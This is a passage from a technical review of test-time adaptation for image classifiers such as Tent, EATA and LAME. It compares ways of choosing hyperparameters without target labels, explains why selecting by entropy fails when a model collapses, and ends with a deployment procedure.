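| Median of the settings | 54.46% | 64.21% | 65.39% | 65.81% |
| Lowest entropy | 5.32% | 25.94% | 57.94% | 66.10% |

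With 10 images per batch, choosing the setting by source accuracy came within 0.3 points of choosing it by the test labels. The median setting was only one point better than no adaptation, and the setting with the lowest entropy was 48 points worse.

Source accuracy is a good guide because a model that has collapsed on the new data usually fails on the old data too. Cygert and colleagues found that it clearly separates settings that work from those that ruin the model, though it usually doesn't identify the best setting. Measuring it requires labeled source data, which fully test-time adaptation doesn't allow, but a supplier who still has the data could do so before shipping the model.

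Agreement between predictions on altered copies of an input also worked well here, but a fully collapsed model gets a perfect score because it gives every copy the same label. Cygert and colleagues found that this score differed only slightly between good and bad settings.

#### Why entropy is the worst judge

Tent minimizes entropy under every setting, so a ranking by final entropy mostly reflects how strongly each setting minimizes it. This does no harm while all the candidates are still improving. But once one of them collapses, its entropy is close to zero, lower than that of any working setting. If one setting classifies 80% of the vehicle's pictures correctly with a mean entropy of 0.4, and another labels every picture "car" with a mean entropy of 0.04, choosing the lowest entropy selects the second.

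The results for larger batches fit this explanation. The CIFAR-100-C stream has 150,000 images, enough for 15,000 updates with batches of 10 but only about 1,200 with batches of 128. Strong settings therefore have less time to fail with the larger batches, and the penalty for choosing by entropy falls from 55 points to 1.5. On ImageNet-R, with 64 or 128 images per batch, the best setting had the lowest entropy. An operator can't rely on choosing by entropy without knowing that none of the candidates has collapsed.

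Watching entropy over time doesn't solve the problem either. In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) ran entropy minimization at three learning rates on images sorted by class. The model collapsed at two of the rates, but the entropy curves alone didn't show which two.

#### Effects on comparisons between methods

Choosing settings with test labels can also favor methods that have more settings to tune. EATA has thresholds and a penalty weight in addition to the learning rate and momentum. With settings chosen by test labels, it averaged 50.94% accuracy over the five datasets, compared with 48.31% for Tent. Tent did better than EATA under four of the five scores that choose settings without target labels. An operator who picks EATA for its published accuracy may be unable to reproduce its advantage over Tent.

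The candidates should always include the unadapted model, because on some data no setting improves on it. In DomainNet-126, a model trained on photographs is tested on clipart, sketches and paintings. With batches of 10, the best of Tent's eight settings reached 52.24% accuracy, below the unadapted model's 54.71%.

### Settings carried over from other data

Rusak and colleagues avoid target labels by tuning on other images. They tune on the held-out corruptions of ImageNet-C and use the same settings on the other large datasets. For small images, they use settings tuned on the held-out corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. The procedure requires only public labeled data. It produced the gains on artistic renditions described earlier but also the failure of EfficientNet-L2 on infographics, so settings that work well on the tuning data can still fail on the target data.

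Cygert and colleagues found that Tent's settings transferred well from ImageNet-C until they made the stream longer by repeating the test data ten times, again with 10 images per batch.

| How Tent's setting was chosen | CIFAR-100-C, once | CIFAR-100-C, ten times | ImageNet-R, once | ImageNet-R, ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.55% | 53.55% | 36.17% | 36.17% |
| Labels of all test images | 60.16% | 60.36% | 38.92% | 38.94% |
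| Accuracy on source data | 59.93% | 60.36% | 37.43% | 37.92% |
| Best setting on ImageNet-C | 59.56% | 28.68% | 38.92% | 20.20% |
| Agreement between copies | 59.56% | 36.09% | 38.30% | 37.78% |
| Median of the settings | 54.46% | 13.90% | 37.55% | 27.12% |

Repeating the stream changed neither the images nor the network, so the drop from 59.56% to 28.68% comes from running longer. A setting that quickly reaches good accuracy may collapse later, which a short tuning run can't show. Some of the eight settings remained stable, and selecting by source accuracy found one of them on both datasets.

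Settings tuned on one scenario can also fail on another when the order or frequency of the classes differs. Boudiaf and colleagues built 12 validation scenarios from three ImageNet-based datasets, with balanced or unbalanced classes and with shuffled or grouped images. They tuned Tent on each scenario in turn and tested it on all 12. In the worst combination, accuracy was 66 points below the unadapted model's.

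They then used one release of ResNet-50 to choose the single setting with the best average over the 12 scenarios, and applied that setting to other networks. The table gives average accuracies over seven new scenarios.

| Network | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original release | 52.07% | 49.31% | 49.74% |
| ResNet-50, Torchvision release | 53.39% | 50.43% | 28.54% |
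| ResNet-50, self-supervised training | 47.68% | 41.07% | 37.00% |
| ResNet-18 | 47.28% | – | 28.59% |
| ResNet-101 | 54.93% | – | 53.04% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 62.67% | – | 53.27% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.69% | – | 54.00% |

The models in the first two rows have the same architecture and ordinary supervised training on the same data, and their accuracies before adaptation differ by little more than a point. Under the same settings, Tent lowered the accuracy of one by 2 points and the other by 25. Recomputing the statistics lowered accuracy by about 3 points in both cases, so the gradient steps probably caused most of the difference between the two drops. The operator should therefore test the settings again if a supplier replaces a model with a new version.

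These results may understate how well Tent can work. Boudiaf and colleagues used Adam with learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the lowest of which was the rate Wang and colleagues had used with Adam. A smaller rate might have prevented some of the failures. Three of the seven test scenarios also grouped images by class or video, which is hard for Tent.

Rusak and colleagues, by contrast, call self-learning "robust to hyperparameter choices". They studied fixed shifts, whereas Boudiaf and colleagues varied the class balance and the order of the images. It is therefore reasonable to reuse settings when the network is the same and the stream resembles the tuning data in length, class mix and order. An operator can imitate some of the stream's conditions by sorting public labeled images, repeating them or making their classes unbalanced before tuning on them.

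Boudiaf and colleagues' method, LAME, needs no learning rate because it leaves the network unchanged. Instead, it adjusts the predictions in each batch so that images with similar features tend to get the same label. It raised the original ResNet-50's average accuracy from 52.07% to 55.70%. The gain came from unbalanced or grouped streams. LAME didn't help on shuffled, balanced data, so it can't replace Tent for a camera that records a varied mix of objects in steady fog.

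### The number of steps

The stopping point would be hard to choose even with labels. Zhao and colleagues used the true labels to choose the best model for each batch, and this failed too. In online adaptation, each batch starts from the parameters left by the previous one. Extra steps may raise accuracy on the current batch but fit the parameters so closely to its images that accuracy falls on later batches. A rule based on one batch at a time can't account for this effect.

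The best setting can also change during a stream. Cygert and colleagues followed SAR on ImageNet-R, choosing among its settings after every batch by the agreement between altered copies. This method selected the best setting very early, but that setting's accuracy then declined steadily, and the method didn't switch to a better one until around batch 1,100.

A fixed reset interval makes this problem easier. If the model returns to its source parameters every 1,000 updates, an operator only needs settings that work for 1,000 updates, and can test them on public data in a run of that length. Without resets, adaptation can continue for longer than any tuning run. For offline use, one pass over the data is a cautious stopping point, since Rusak and colleagues got most of their gain in the first pass.

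### The two roles of the batch

In a network with batch normalization, Tent uses each batch both to estimate the normalization statistics and to average the gradient. For unrelated images, the random error in both shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so cutting the batch from 64 images to 16 roughly doubles it.

The batch size B also sets the number of updates, which is N/B for a stream of N images. With a steady gradient and a learning rate η, plain gradient descent therefore moves the parameters a distance proportional to ηN/B, so a smaller batch at the same rate moves them further. To match a rate of 0.00025 at 64 images, batches of 10 would need a rate of about 0.00004. Wang and colleagues scaled their original rate in the same way.

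A smaller learning rate can't correct noisy normalization statistics. Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C rose from 60.16% with 10 images per batch to 65.62% with 32 and 67.59% with 128, even though the best learning rate and momentum were chosen for each size using test labels. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the statistics, and most of the improvement occurs by 32 images. Poor choices of learning rate and momentum also reduced accuracy less with larger batches. The median setting was 5.7 points below the best at 10 images but less than 2 points below it at the larger sizes.

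With layer normalization, each image has its own statistics, so Tent uses the batch only to average the gradient. In their survey of online methods, Wang, Luo et al. found that Tent's results on a vision transformer varied a lot between batch sizes of 1 and 16 but little between 16 and 128. But Niu et al. and Nielen et al. found that single images worked almost as well as batches of 64. The learning rate may explain the disagreement, because adapting on single images at the same rate makes 16 times as many updates as adapting on batches of 16.

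Larger batches have drawbacks besides memory use. They delay the first prediction until the batch is full, and they are more likely to mix conditions. *Learning to Adapt to Online Streams with Distribution Shifts* (2023) tested Tent on changing CIFAR-10 streams with batches of 10, 50, 64 and 200, and batches of 10 did worst on most streams. It suggests that each condition must last much longer than one batch, because Tent needs a batch to come from a single domain. Very large batches also allow few updates, which may be why the entropy steps helped least with batches of 512 images in the August 2026 study.

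### A procedure for deployment

The steps below combine measured results with judgement.

1. Run the source model and test-time normalization alongside Tent, at least on a sample of batches. There is good evidence that Tent can do worse than either. The comparison also gives a limit without labels: if Tent and the source model disagree on 3% of the inputs, their accuracies on those inputs can't differ by more than 3 points. When they disagree on 40%, the operator can't tell from this which is better, and the decision to keep or stop Tent is a judgement.

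2. Start with a low learning rate, scaled to the batch size. Several experiments support this, including the one in which a tenfold reduction turned a loss into a gain for a vision transformer. A rate that is too low gives roughly the accuracy of test-time normalization, or of the source model if the network has no batch normalization. A rate that is too high can ruin the model. The exact starting value is a judgement, and on an endless stream a low rate may only delay the collapse.

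3. Log how often the model predicts each class, and compare the counts with those of the source model. The reported collapses support this as a warning sign, but the level that should trigger an alarm is a judgement. The counts also miss errors that leave the classes balanced.

4. Fix the reset rule before deployment. Long benchmark streams provide strong evidence for resetting. The interval of 1,000 updates comes from labeled, corrupted ImageNet images, so using it for another system is a judgement. So is deciding on it in advance, but an operator without labels has little basis for a better decision later.

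5. Check a small labeled sample from the new data if someone can provide one. In most of Cygert and colleagues' experiments, 100 random labels led to settings within a point of the best. At an accuracy of 60%, an estimate from 100 images has a standard error of about 5 points, enough to detect a collapse but not to separate two good settings. Testing both versions on the same images is more precise. If exactly one of them is right on 10 of the 100 images, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. On ImageNetV2, where adaptation hardly matters, choosing by 100 labels gave 57.69%, a point below the source model, so a small measured advantage is no reason to turn adaptation on. An operator who can get labels throughout deployment could also use them for the updates. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) spends a limited label budget on selected batches, and changing any one of its three selection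 settings moved the average error by at most 0.5 points.
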